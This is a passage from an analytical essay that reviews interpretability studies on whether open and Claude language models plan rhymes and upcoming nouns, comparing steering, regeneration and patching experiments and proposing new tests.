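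A simpler explanation is that the direction that stands for "accountant" might overlap with the direction that makes the model output "an". If some other process favoured both articles after "is", this overlap would be enough to make the model choose "an" over "a". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the "accountant" features again, but froze all the model's other features at their usual values so that the change could only affect the output directly. Setting the features to zero now did less harm, and multiplying them lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of the influence therefore passes through the features between "accountant" and the output.

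Steering in prose gave a similar result. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the same noun features during the children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. If "accountant" primed "an" because the two words often appear together, the article should have appeared there too.

Retrieval is harder to rule out. A model might store "an accountant" as a single long word beginning with "an", in which case it would have nothing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen respond with a second task of 360 sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the right continuation is "is 1". Features for "1" help to produce "is", and it is much less plausible that a model stores "is 1 dog left" as a unit. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because "there is 1" is also a common sequence.

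The is/are task also shows what happens when the wrong verb is already in place. The smaller models still give the right number and write "there are 1 dog", so their failure to write "is" does not come from bad arithmetic. The two largest, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, more often change the number to suit the verb: given "is" where the answer is more than one, they tend to write "1". If the number were a fixed end and the verb a means to it, the number should have survived at the cost of the grammar. Here the influence runs in both directions, as it would if number and verb were simply linked. The nouns held out only a little better. Given the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun next in 30% to 40% of cases. (The interpretation is an inference; Hanna and Ameisen used these results to show that the small models could do the sums.)

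Even where the noun does bring about the article, the choice is between two words, and a fixed rule can make it: if the coming noun begins with a vowel sound, write "an". A model could follow that rule with one learned connection from each such noun to the features that promote "an". It would then resemble the heater with a dial and no sensors, and an explanation by goals would fail Bennett's unity condition, because one mechanical rule covers all the cases. Maar and colleagues widened the test to answers to questions, with 20 pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart", but the choice of article in their task is the same one. (The comparison with the heater and the use of Bennett's condition are inferences.)

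Hanna and Ameisen ran a small experiment in Chinese, which requires a measure word between a number and a noun, rather like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The right measure word depends on the noun. They wrote ten sentences that call for ten different measure words, then replaced the features for one sentence's noun with those for another's. The measure word changed to match the new noun in about 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest. Freezing the other features roughly halved the effect. Ten options make a better test than two, but a model could still produce this result by using a list that pairs nouns with measure words.

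In Spanish, where the choice of "el" or "la" depends on the noun's gender, the method mostly failed. The models had few features for the upcoming noun, and changing those features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen think the models' weak Spanish may be the cause. They also conclude that the Qwen-3 models acquire such abilities piecemeal, with common cases first and a separate mechanism for each kind of task. One would expect this pattern from a collection of learned rules. A general capacity to choose words because they lead to other words should carry over more easily from one kind of agreement to another, at least in a language the model handles well.

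## Whether the rewritten words lead to the new rhyme

A new word in the middle of a line is a means to the new rhyme, such as "light", only if it makes that rhyme more likely than the original words did. Two studies from 2026 measured this and seem to disagree. Maar and colleagues removed the first line of the couplet and found that the second line still tended to lead to its rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering, and found that the new rhyme followed the original words as often as the rewritten ones.

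### Taking the first line away

Maar and colleagues studied 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose ten rhyme families, or groups of words that rhyme with one another, such as the "-ight", "-ing" and "-oat" words. Each family had 105 first lines, most of them written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers used 85 of these lines to compute the steering and 20 to test it.

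In symbols, their averaged difference for steering from family 1 to family 2 is

$$\mathbf{s}_{1\to 2} = m\left(\frac{1}{85}\sum_{p\in P_2}\mathbf{x}(p)\;-\;\frac{1}{85}\sum_{p\in P_1}\mathbf{x}(p)\right), \qquad m = 1.5$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two sets of 85 lines and $\mathbf{x}(p)$ is the model's activity at one layer and one token of line $p$. (The published formula has plain sums, but the text describes averages.) They added it at either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. For each model and pair of families, they kept the layer and token where steering worked best. Choosing the best setting flatters the success rate of the steering, but it does not directly favour lines that lead up to their rhyme. (The last point is an inference.)

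The researchers steered the models between 20 pairs of rhyme families and sampled 1,000 second lines for each pair, 50 for each test line. Most models ended their lines in the new family about as often as they found a correct rhyme without steering. In one example, Gemma2 9B continued "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it favoured "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

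To measure whether words like "bathed in a golden" lead to "light", the researchers removed the last word and the first line, which contained the token they had steered, and gave the model the rest. Nothing in the remaining text showed that it had to rhyme. The model then regenerated the last word, and the researchers counted how often it belonged to the intended rhyme family. If it did so more often than chance, the remaining words in the line must have caused this.

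Chance is not zero, because some endings are common in any text. Let $r_{ij}$ be the share of lines written to rhyme with family $i$ whose regenerated last word belongs to family $j$. In this notation, which is not the paper's own, the two averages are

$$\text{regeneration rate} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i} r_{ii}, \qquad \text{chance} = \frac{1}{90}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} r_{ij}$$

A family with many common words raises both averages, so it gives the models no unfair advantage.

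In all 23 models, the regeneration rate for unsteered lines was above chance. Steered lines led to the new rhyme family about as often as unsteered lines led to their own. Maar and colleagues plot these rates but don't print the numbers, so their text shows the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. To check whether the steering had merely swapped a word fragment shared by the whole family, they repeated the analysis using only first lines whose last word is a single token in every model, and the results hardly changed.

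Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. There it comes close to replacing "wing" with another word, so the result shows mainly that a model writes a suitable line when the required rhyme changes. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In those two models it changed the rhyme slightly less often, but the regeneration rates were similar. These newline results are better evidence of a plan, because the activity at "wing" stays as it was. (The comparison is an inference.)

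In Gemma3 27B, the researchers also prevented the second line from drawing on the newline, on the last word before it, or on both. The model rhymed badly when both were blocked. When only one was blocked, it still rhymed and its lines still led up to the rhyme, so either token is enough for some preparation. The highest regeneration rates required access to both.

### Other reasons for a high regeneration rate

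A line can lead to its rhyme because of its subject. A first line that ends in "bright" is often about light or darkness, and a second line on the same subject may lead to "night" without any plan. The chance baseline comes from lines written for other rhymes, which probably have other subjects, so it does not remove this effect.

Steered lines are better evidence, because the first line was written for a different rhyme. But the steering vector averages over 85 lines, so it can include any meaning that the "-ight" lines have in common. Maar and colleagues limited this problem by replacing training sets in which too many lines ended in the same word. Even so, "golden" is related in meaning to "light", and priming could have produced it. (The objections in this paragraph and the last are inferences from the design.)

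Stock phrases also score well. In a separate trial, the researchers used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool similar to a transcoder, to steer Gemma2 9B from "-eep" to "-ight" at the newline. The model produced the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 lines. The five published examples include lines that end with "day and night" and "with all their might". Each of these phrases makes its last word very likely, but the model may begin preparing for the rhyme only two or three words from the end.

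Other lines by the same model show no preparation at all. One first line described a house of "sturdy, reddish brick". Without steering, Gemma2 9B wrote in one sample "And stood for years, a testament to stick". Steered towards "-ore", it wrote in another "And stood for years, a testament to yore". Everything before the last word is identical, so the model reached the new rhyme without changing its means, and "a testament to" leads naturally to neither word. Gemma2 9B apparently writes towards a rhyme in some lines and attaches one at the end in others. (This is an inference from a few published samples.)

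Maar and colleagues also measured how early the steering affects the second line. They compared the steered and unsteered models' probabilities at each token and recorded where the most likely next word first differed. An early difference shows that the rhyme influences the words before it, but not that those words help the model reach it. Among couplets that rhymed reliably, earlier influence did not necessarily mean better rhyming. In some lines, a suitable rhyme word appeared before the line would naturally have ended, an error that priming predicts.

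The effect of steering is measured by rhyme family, and control over single words was weaker. To test single-word control, the researchers used the first line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", which rhymes with both "night" and "light". They built a steering vector from a few first lines that each led to one of those two words at least 80% of the time. Steering at the newline changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. The researchers suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

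Comparisons between the 23 models also need care. Jacopin points out that the same multiplier of 1.5 pushes models with very different strength, because the averaged difference has a length of 4 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116 in Gemma 2 2B. When he applied the method to Llama 3.2 3B, the share of lines that rhymed fell from 60% to 30%, but in Gemma 2 2B it rose. The effects were still opposite when he matched the strength of the push.

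### Keeping the first line and the steering

Hanna and Ameisen studied couplets in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using 985 first lines written by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote a full rhyme about 60% of the time and at least matched the vowel about 80% of the time. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", it wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit". With the same first line, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote "A love that time cannot undo", which matches only the vowel.

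These models represent a rhyme in parts, with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. Hanna and Ameisen searched for these features automatically by looking for ones that respond to short, varied tokens with the same opening vowel or closing consonant. This method picks out few wrong features but misses many right ones. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 and added the rhyme features of a randomly chosen couplet at seven times their usual strength. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if matching the vowel alone counts.

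In the two largest models, steering also changed the words before the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen counted how many tokens a new line shared with the original before the two diverged. In these models, steered lines diverged sooner than lines that differed only through random sampling. In the two smallest models, steering had no more effect than sampling.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the new words helped by removing the last word from both the original second line and the steered one. They then had the model supply the missing word, with the first line in place and the steering towards the new rhyme still on. If the rewritten words prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after them than after the original words. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. They conclude that the models plan forward but show no strong backward planning in couplets,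 although the results for the larger models lean slightly towards it.

"About equally" leaves room for a modest effect. If the 14-billion-parameter model took this test on every couplet it had rhymed, there were about 590, and two rates near 40% could differ by up to six percentage points through chance alone. If the researchers used only the 100 couplets per model for which they had traced the workings, the margin is about 14 points. (These estimates are inferences, and they treat the two sets of answers as independent.)

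With the steering switched off, the original rhyme followed the original words nearly 100% of the time and the rewritten words about 60% of the time. This difference is weak evidence that the original words had prepared for the original rhyme, because the researchers had kept only couplets that the model had rhymed correctly. Restoring the model's own words therefore almost guaranteed the same ending, and the researchers note that this selection inflates the figure of nearly 100%.

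In Hanna and Ameisen's account, Qwen-3 writes most of a couplet's second line with little planning, so the earlier words might have little effect on the rhyme. Features that mark the approaching end of the line then become active, and the model retrieves the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen raised those features to five times their usual strength early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too soon. Sometimes a model produced several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Turning the same features down reduced correct rhymes to below 20% in all but the smallest model, on couplets that the models had previously rhymed.

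Ma and Rui found the same dependence on the first line in Qwen3-32B, using both patching tests and steering vectors.

### Phrases that lead to a word in prose

Hanna and Ameisen looked for preparation in the children's stories where raising a feature for "night" produced "She saw a cat in the night". Prose has no first line from which a model could retrieve a rhyme, so retrieval did not complicate the test. They used 100 story openings, each 5 to 15 tokens long, and up to ten target words per model.

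A program checked for the target word, and a Claude model judged whether the text made sense up to that point. Claude agreed with human judgements in 80 of 100 test cases. Its judgements about whether the earlier words had changed to suit the target were unreliable, so the researchers assessed 100 continuations per model themselves. They looked for phrases such as "had a recurring dream" that suited the target and had no counterpart in the unsteered text. Larger models adapted their words more often, but the best success rate was the 10% mentioned earlier.

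Judging by eye whether a phrase suits a word is a looser standard than having a model regenerate the word. "She saw a cat in the" could continue with "garden" or "tree" as easily as "night", whereas "a recurring" leads to very few words besides "dream". Both examples count as adaptation here, but they would probably score very differently if a model had to supply the missing word, which the researchers did not test. The features behind these phrases appeared in only a small minority of the couplets.

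### Why the two couplet tests disagree

Differences between the models explain at most part of the discrepancy, because both studies include Qwen3 models, and Maar and colleagues found regeneration above chance in every model they tested. The unit of measurement doesn't explain it either, because both couplet tests count any word with the right rhyme.

The steering methods could matter more. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the sound features that their rule had found, while an averaged difference also includes whatever the rule would miss, along with any shared meaning. A writer can lead up to "light" more easily than to a vowel and a consonant, so the averaged vector may have given the models more to prepare for. (This explanation is an inference.)

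The most important difference is that one test removes the first line and the other keeps it. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose steering takes full effect in 40 of 100 couplets and fails in the rest. Where it takes effect, a model may prepare for the new rhyme, choose it late by looking back at the first line, or do both. Without the first line, words that prepare for the new rhyme lead to it 30% of the time, and all other words do 3% of the time.

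| What the model does | New rhyme after rewritten / original words, with first line and steering | New rhyme after rewritten / original words alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares and also chooses late | 40% / 40% | 14% / 3% |
| Only chooses late | 40% / 40% | 3% / 3% |
| Only prepares | 14% / 3% | 14% / 3% |

If two models both choose the rhyme late, the test can't distinguish one that prepares from one that doesn't while the first line and steering are in place. When only the rewritten words remain, a model that prepares gives the same result whether or not it also chooses late. A late choice can therefore hide preparation. It can also replace it, because there is little need for preparation when a model can always look back.

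The hiding is complete here only because steering either takes full effect or fails. Suppose instead that the model prepared in every couplet, and that each had a 40% chance of a late choice and otherwise an ending that followed from its words. The new rhyme would then follow the rewritten words 58% of the time and the original words 42%, a gap that Hanna and Ameisen would probably have noticed. Their data could show which case is closer to the truth. If a late choice hides the preparation, the couplets that reach the new rhyme after the original words should be largely the same ones that reach it after the rewritten words. (The example, the calculation and the proposed check are inferences.)

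If both studies are right about the Qwen models, these models prepare for a rhyme to some extent but don't need the preparation to reach it. The preparation could still be a means. If a room has two heaters, each with its own thermostat, switching off one may leave the temperature unchanged because the other makes up the difference, even if the first had been heating the room. Hanna and Ameisen left the equivalent of the second heater running, while Maar and colleagues switched it off.

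The regeneration result is therefore the one that bears more directly on means-end flexibility. It is evidence of end-dependence in the full sense, since the rewritten words not only differ from the old ones but also suit the new rhyme. The evidence is moderate, because it concerns rhyme families and its size is unclear, and priming or stock phrases could account for part of it. The result from Hanna and Ameisen limits what follows from it: at least in Qwen-3, a successful new rhyme is not evidence that the words before it were needed. (This assessment is an inference from the two designs.)

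### What a decisive test would measure

A decisive test would combine the two designs in the same model and on the same couplets. The best candidate is Gemma3 27B, steered at the newline, because this leaves the last word of the first line alone. The experimenter would let the model write a steered and an unsteered line, remove the last word of each, and have the model supply it both with and without access to the first line. The result without access would measure preparation, and the difference between the two conditions would measure how much a late choice contributes. (This design and the additions that follow are inferences; neither team has carried them out.)

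Removing only the last word cannot show how early the preparation begins. The experimenter should therefore also cut each line after its first word, its second, and so on, and let the model finish it without the first line or any steering. The quantity to measure is

$$L(k) = P(\text{the line ends in the new rhyme} \mid w_1,\dots,w_k)$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_k$ are the words that remain. If $L(k)$ for steered lines rises above its value for unsteered lines only at the last two words, a stock phrase is enough to explain the result. If the gap opens in the middle of the line, preparation began earlier. Priming would remain possible even then, so the experimenter would also have to look for words that raise $L(k)$ although they have no link in meaning with the target.

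Preparation may improve the sense of a line more than its rhyme, since "a testament to yore" rhymes without any preparation. The test should therefore measure both whether the last word rhymes and how well it fits the line.

The result can also depend on how successes are counted. In the test where Jacopin injected "around" at the newline, lines ending in the new rhyme family rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. But nearly all the steered lines began with "around", and some also ended with it. When he excluded every line containing "around", 20 unsteered lines and no steered lines ended in the new family.

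## Whether a model corrects its course within a line

A model can show persistence only if something disturbs its progress toward an end. In a line of verse, the disturbance can be a few words in the middle that lead away from the target. Writing token by token seems well suited to recovery, because before the model computes each new token, it processes everything it has written, including any words that led the line astray.

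### Rereading and correcting

The thermostat's rule, $u_{new} = u + g\,(r - T)$, uses a setting $r$, a measured temperature $T$ and the difference between them. The corresponding rule for the second line of a couplet is

$$w_{k+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid F,\, w_1,\dots,w_k)$$

where $F$ is the first line and the sign $\sim$ means that the software draws the next word from these probabilities. The words so far resemble $T$, since they show where the line has got to. The first line, or a target word represented at the newline, could serve as $r$. The formula would look the same whether or not anything in the model corresponded to the difference.

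Rereading its own output is not enough for a model to correct its course. For example, a model might print even numbers by adding two to the last one. If its "4" is changed to a "5", it reads the 5 correctly but goes on to print 7, 9, 11 and never returns to even numbers.

The case for a feedback loop starts from conditional completion, which multiplies each possible next word's ordinary probability by the chance that the line will still end in the target word if that word is chosen. When the line has drifted away from the target, the second factor most favors words that lead back to it. A model that approximated this calculation would correct its course without computing a separate error, just as a thermostat could look up the response to each temperature reading in a table instead of subtracting the reading from the set temperature.

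On the other side, any fluent model continues sensibly from whatever words it has, with or without a target. A line that recovers its sense after an odd word is therefore no evidence of correction unless it also returns to the same end. (Both arguments are inferences from the definitions.)

A feedback loop would need a target that stays available as the line grows, and some activity that depends on how far the words so far have strayed from that target. Researchers have found such targets in several models, but the evidence for such activity is much weaker.

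### A target that stays in place

Each attention layer contains many heads, which each move information from certain earlier positions to the current one. In the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two heads, in layers 30 and 31, that read the rhyme information. They steered the model at the newline and looked at points near the middle of the second line where steering strongly changed the next word. Then they removed the steering and copied in only the outputs these two heads had produced during the steered run.

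To measure the effect, they compared the model's scores for the first token of the steered ending and the first token of the original one. If $D$ is the difference between the two scores, the share of the steering effect that the heads recover is

$$\frac{D_{\text{heads only}} - D_{\text{unsteered}}}{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

| Opening of the second line | Unsteered ending | Steered ending | Share recovered |
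|---|---|---|---|
| "And stood for years, enduring" | "every trick" | "sun and rain" | 89% |
| "Now he's laid upon the floor," | "in vain" | "quite sick" | 59% |
| "Soaring above" | "where true joy will sing" | "bathed in golden light" | 93% |
| "Echoing whispers of legends, though the" | "day and the night" | "the ages they sing" | 66% |

In the first couplet, $D$ is −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with it, and 4.61 with the two heads alone. Without steering, "every" is about 13 times as likely as "sun", but the two heads alone make "sun" about 100 times as likely as "every". In the last couplet, the two heads narrow the gap, but the original ending remains more likely. The four couplets were chosen at points where steering had a large effect, so they show that the heads can carry the rhyme information, but not how often they do.

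The two heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline, and to nothing else. This pattern stays the same throughout the second line, although what the heads supply affects the next word mainly near the end. They therefore resemble the wire from a thermostat's dial. They deliver the setting, but they do not draw on the words of the second line, so they cannot deliver a reading of where the line has got to. If a comparison takes place, it is more likely to happen in the MLP layers that follow, from 30 to 39, which turn the rhyme information into specific words. Maar and colleagues did not test whether those layers respond differently when the words so far suit the rhyme badly. (The comparison with the dial is an inference.)

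Ma and Rui traced where the rhyme information sits in larger models by patching one layer at a time. In Gemma-3-27B, overwriting the first line's last word changes the rhyme when the patch is in the early layers, but the effect drops sharply around layer 30. At about the same depth, overwriting the newline begins to change the rhyme. This effect peaks in layer 33, where the patch redirects the rhyme in 63% of lines (95% interval 48% to 78%). Five heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information from the word to the newline. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads carried to the newline, they redirected the rhyme in 57% of lines, about nine-tenths of the peak effect.

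No other model tested showed this shift. The largest Qwen and Llama models continued to rely on the first line's last word, and patching at that word was effective at every layer.

Ma and Rui's prompts also supplied the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". Overwriting the activity at any one of those words never produced the new rhyme, in any model. The rhyme does not seem to pass along the line from word to word, as a running plan would. Each new word can draw on a store further back, although a plan held at several words at once would also survive a patch to one of them. (This reading is an inference.)

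A store further back helps persistence, because later words cannot alter the activity at earlier ones. Four awkward words in the second line leave the stored rhyme as it was, just as an open window leaves the dial at 20 °C. But it also makes one kind of persistence cheap. A model that ignores the rhyme until the last word will rhyme after almost any detour, since it had no course from which to stray. Nagel's formula excludes such cases by requiring that the system would have missed its goal if it had carried on as before. (The application to rhyme is an inference.)

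### A gauge for the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen found features in Qwen-3 that track how near the end of a line is. In their example, the 14-billion-parameter model completes "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". These features become active partway through the second line and direct attention back to the end of the first, where other features mark a line that has just ended. The "-ayed" sound then moves into the second line and stays active until the model writes "laid". The features for a completed line then become active again, and the model stops.

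The researchers counted a feature as marking the approaching end of a line if at least seven of the ten places where it responds most strongly lie two to four tokens before a line break. They counted it as marking a completed line if a line break immediately follows at least seven of the ten.

Changing the completed-line features altered the line as expected. When Hanna and Ameisen raised them to five times their strength after only two tokens, the model ended the line early. When they made them strongly negative after a finished couplet, the model wrote far past the normal length. Making them negative at the end of the first line left the text fluent but cut the share of correct rhymes to below 20% in all but the smallest model, apparently because the model could no longer locate through attention the place where the rhyme was stored.

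Falsifying a reading is a good way to identify a sensor. If someone warms a thermostat's sensor with a hand, the heater turns down in a cold room. Raising the approaching-end features early had a comparable effect, since the models then rhymed too soon. This is real evidence that the line's progress affects what the model writes next. But the features register how near the line is to its end, which is different from how well its words lead to the rhyme. A kitchen timer also registers the approach of an end, and it rings whether or not the cake has risen. (The comparisons and the conclusion are inferences.)

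Claude Sonnet 4.5 also keeps track of line length. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that when the model was asked to continue passages with regular line breaks, it broke its own lines at about the right column. The researchers read and changed the model's activity with a "Jacobian lens", which assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction in that activity. Moving the activity in a word's direction makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to write that word now or later.

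When they asked for the length of a line, the model answered "46", and replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed its answer to "65". The same replacement did not move the line breaks. Whatever governs the breaks therefore lies outside the part of the activity that the lens reads. A gauge of how far a line had strayed from its rhyme could be equally invisible, so failing to find one with the lens would be weak evidence against it. (The last step is an inference.)

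### Commitment within a single step

There is also evidence against correction. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) argues that small models settle on an answer in their early layers and that no later layer reverses it. He calls this "prolepsis". The study covers Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

The paper's first version treated the last token of the prompt as the counterpart of the newline in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The corrected version of July 2026 withdraws that comparison, because further tests showed that steering at the newline has no effect on the rhyme in either model. The choice happens at the last token before the rhyme word, when there is no room left in the line to change course.

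Jacopin tested whether a second injection could reverse the effect of the first in Gemma 2 2B, using a poem that stopped just before its last word. He suppressed the features for the "-out" sound and injected "around" from layer 22 on, which gave "around" a probability of 0.457. He then injected "back" at the same token in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength. At the highest strength, the probability of "around" rose slightly, to 0.509, and that of "back" rose from less than one in a billion to about one in 70,000, which is still negligible. The injection had no effect on an attention head in layer 21 that carries the rhyme decision.

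The last observation carries no weight, because layer 21 finishes its work before layer 23 begins. Nothing injected in layers 23 to 25 could have changed that head during the same step. The test also lacks a control in which "back" goes into those layers without "around", so "back" may simply be a weak injection there. And it covers a single pair of words. (These objections are inferences from the design.)

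The evidence from Llama 3.2 1B comes from 89 pairs of factual prompts, in which Jacopin replaced the activity at the words that distinguished one subject from another. This changed 134 of 596 predictions when he did it in the first four layers and none in the last four. That could mean that the prediction was already settled by the last layers, or only that the necessary information about the subject had already passed to later words. Jacopin says the pattern may be a general property of how these networks add each layer's output to a running total.

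Even a sound demonstration would concern the choice of one word. Layers follow one another within a single step, while a line takes many steps, and the model computes each with the previous word in view. Rosenblueth and colleagues' snake cannot correct a strike once it has begun, but it can strike again at a frog that has moved. A model that never reversed a word once chosen could still choose the next one to make up for it. (This, too, is an inference.)

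### Words already in the way

Testing whether a model compensates for a misleading word requires inserting one into the line. No published study appears to have done this with a planted rhyme and several misleading words, but three experiments come close.

The first is the test in which Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models the wrong article. They suggest that where a model still wrote the intended noun next, it was planning for that noun strongly enough to override the article. But "a accountant" reaches the end by ignoring the obstacle. A writer who needed "accountant" after "a" could write "a chartered accountant", which is a small detour of exactly the kind that persistence predicts. The researchers counted only the next word, so they would have scored that answer as a failure. The continuations might already contain such repairs, if the models were allowed to write a few more words.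 (The alternative scoring is an inference.)

The second is the test in which Lindsey and colleagues injected "green" with the carrot line already fixed up to "His hunger was like a starving". Those six words suited "rabbit", so they stood in the way. When the model reached "green", it more often added a noun first, as in "gremlin green" or "rat's green", than wrote the word at once. The noun gives "starving" something to describe, so these lines do a little to accommodate the obstacle. They don't do much, because "a starving rat's green" still makes no sense. A simpler account is that "starving" called for an animal and the very strong injection then forced out "green". "Gremlin" may even owe its place to its first three letters. (The reading as a detour, and the doubts about it, are inferences.)

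*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a third case. After "The soldier marched into the night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "fight" and "light" directions, the next word after "Prepared to face the" changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended "morning light". The model thus found a sensible way to end on "light" from words it had written on the way to "fight".

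This is a late change of end, though, and not a disturbance on the way to a fixed one. "Prepared to face the" is also no obstacle to "light". The exchange applied at every token, so "light" was active at the very point where the model chose "morning", and "morning light" is a stock phrase that priming or retrieval would also produce. (The assessment is an inference.)

The same study offers a hint of an error signal. When researchers wrote the start of Claude's reply and made it go against Claude's preferences, the lens showed the word "but", which appeared nowhere in the text. When the model failed to keep a forbidden thought out of its activity, the lens showed "damn". So a conflict between forced words and what the model would otherwise have written can leave a trace inside it. Because these examples concern conduct and instructions, an experimenter would still have to show that, in verse,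 a word that leads away from the rhyme leaves such a trace and that the trace makes the following words lead back to the rhyme.

There is a reason to expect models to be poor at this. In ordinary training, a model predicts each word of an existing text, and the text supplies the correct word before the next prediction, whatever the model would have written. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan, and that models which have to live with their own choices during training may plan more. The same reasoning applies to recovery, since a model that never continues from its own mistakes has little occasion to learn how to repair them. (The extension to recovery is an inference.)

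### The forced-detour experiment

The missing experiment would plant a target, force several words that lead elsewhere, and let the model finish the line. Take the first line "The sailor hung his lantern on the wall", and inject "shawl" at the newline only. Left alone, a successfully steered model might write "And wrapped his shoulders in a woollen shawl". The experimenter instead supplies "And poured himself some", which leads towards a drink, and stops intervening. (The design, the lines and the predictions are inferences; all the lines are invented.)

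| What the model does | Predicted line |
|---|---|
| Carries out a stored line without rereading | "And poured himself some shoulders in a shawl" |
| Improvises a rhyme at the end | "And poured himself some rum and drank it all" |
| Writes words primed by "shawl" | "And poured himself some wool, a shawl, some yarn" |
| Retrieves a stock phrase | "And poured himself some warm and woollen shawl" |
| Returns to the target by another route | "And poured himself some rum beneath his shawl" |

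The improvised line is the best verse of the five, so rhyme and good sense cannot be the measure of success. Two probabilities would separate the lines. The first is the probability that an unsteered model gives to the new words after the forced ones, which is low for "warm and woollen". The second is the probability that an unsteered model gives to "shawl" as the next word when it is given only the second line up to that point, which is low after "rum and drank it". Only a line that continues from the forced words and returns to the target should score high on both.

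The experiment would need two controls. The first would use the same forced words without the planted target, to confirm that a model continuing as before would miss "shawl". The second would replace the misleading openings with neutral ones. Ma and Rui's prompts resemble the second control. One patched model completed "and hoped that" with "someone would appear", which fits the new rhyme with "fear", but the opening had not favored a different ending.

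Varying the number of forced words would be a further check. If a model corrects its course, it should fail more often, or write longer lines, as the forced words leave it less room to do so. If the injection merely makes the model produce the target word at the end of the line, the number of forced words should matter much less. The choice of model also matters. Injecting single words at the newline works well in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but outside researchers cannot inspect that model. Gemma-3-27B is open and uses the newline, but steering controls its choice of individual words less reliably.

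Success would still not show whether the model is pursuing a goal or doing conditional completion, which also treats the forced words as given and favours whatever leads from them to "shawl". It could help show whether the model relies on a learned link between "shawl" and the words that usually come before it, or forecasts where each possible word would lead. The forecast should be more reliable than the learned link, which should fail after openings unlike any in the training texts.

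An easier version of this test doesn't require forcing words. Software that samples words in proportion to their probabilities occasionally picks an unlikely one, which disturbs the line. Maar and colleagues sampled 50 second lines for every test prompt, so their data should contain many such cases. Sorting the lines by the probability of their least likely early word would show whether unlikely words lead to worse endings, and whether the next few words make the original rhyme more likely again.

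## Whether the line serves the word, the rhyme or likely text

In the forced-detour experiment, the line "And poured himself some rum and drank it all" would count as a failure because it does not end in "shawl". But "all" rhymes with "wall", so the line would be a success if the model's goal was to produce any rhyme. A test of whether a model varies its means needs a fixed goal, chosen before anyone looks at the lines.

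Three candidates fit most of the published lines: a particular word, a rhyme with the first line, and text that is probable in its context. An undisturbed line usually reaches all of them at once, which is Scheffler's problem of several goals. They come apart only when researchers interfere, as they did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. (The predictions in the table are inferences.)

| Change inside the model | If the end is the word | If the end is a rhyme | If the end is probable text | Commonest endings |
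|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rabbit" suppressed | No prediction, since the end is gone | Another rhyming word | The next likeliest ending, which in a couplet usually rhymes | "it", "habit" |
| Rhyme sound replaced by "-ee" | "rabbit" | A word in "-ee" | A word in "-ee", if the new sound counts as context | "glee", "see" |
| "green" injected where it cannot rhyme | "green" | A rhyming word | A rhyming word | "green" |

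No single column fits all three rows.

### A hierarchy of ends

The line might serve both the word and the rhyme, because the word might itself serve the rhyme. Similarly, when a helper buys what is on a cook's shopping list, the trip serves the list and the list serves the recipe.

In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for the carrot couplet, features for the rhyme sound activate features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features help to select "like". The full graph also contains features for earlier sounds, including a group for words containing "ab", as in "grab". These help explain why "rabbit" and "habit" became the candidates, since both match "grab it" in more than the last syllable.

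The first two rows of the table also fit a hierarchy. When the researchers changed the rhyme, the word changed with it. When they removed the word, the model usually kept the rhyme and used another word.

In the open models, the middle level is harder to find. Maar and colleagues could steer all 23 of their models towards a rhyme family but had much less success with single words. Their test of single words asked for "night" or "light" after a line ending in "tight", so the choice made no difference to the rhyme. If a line in these models serves a sound, and the word comes late, steering should work well between rhymes and badly within one. (This reading is an inference.)

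### "Green" after "light"

Anthropic describes the "green" line as "sensible (but no-longer rhyming)". The loss of the rhyme is a problem for the hierarchy. Lindsey and colleagues printed four poems from their sample of 25, with first lines ending in "light", "fall", "delight" and "Claude". All four second lines rhyme without steering, but none of the eight written with "green" or "rabbit" injected does.

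If the model wanted the word for the sake of the rhyme, it should have dropped a word that could not rhyme. This makes the injection an unintended devaluation test. Rats stopped pressing a lever for food that had made them ill, whereas the model went on writing towards a word that was useless as a rhyme from the start. On this measure it resembles the overtrained rats, which kept pressing out of habit. (Lindsey and colleagues did not present the experiment as a test of this kind; the comparison is an inference.)

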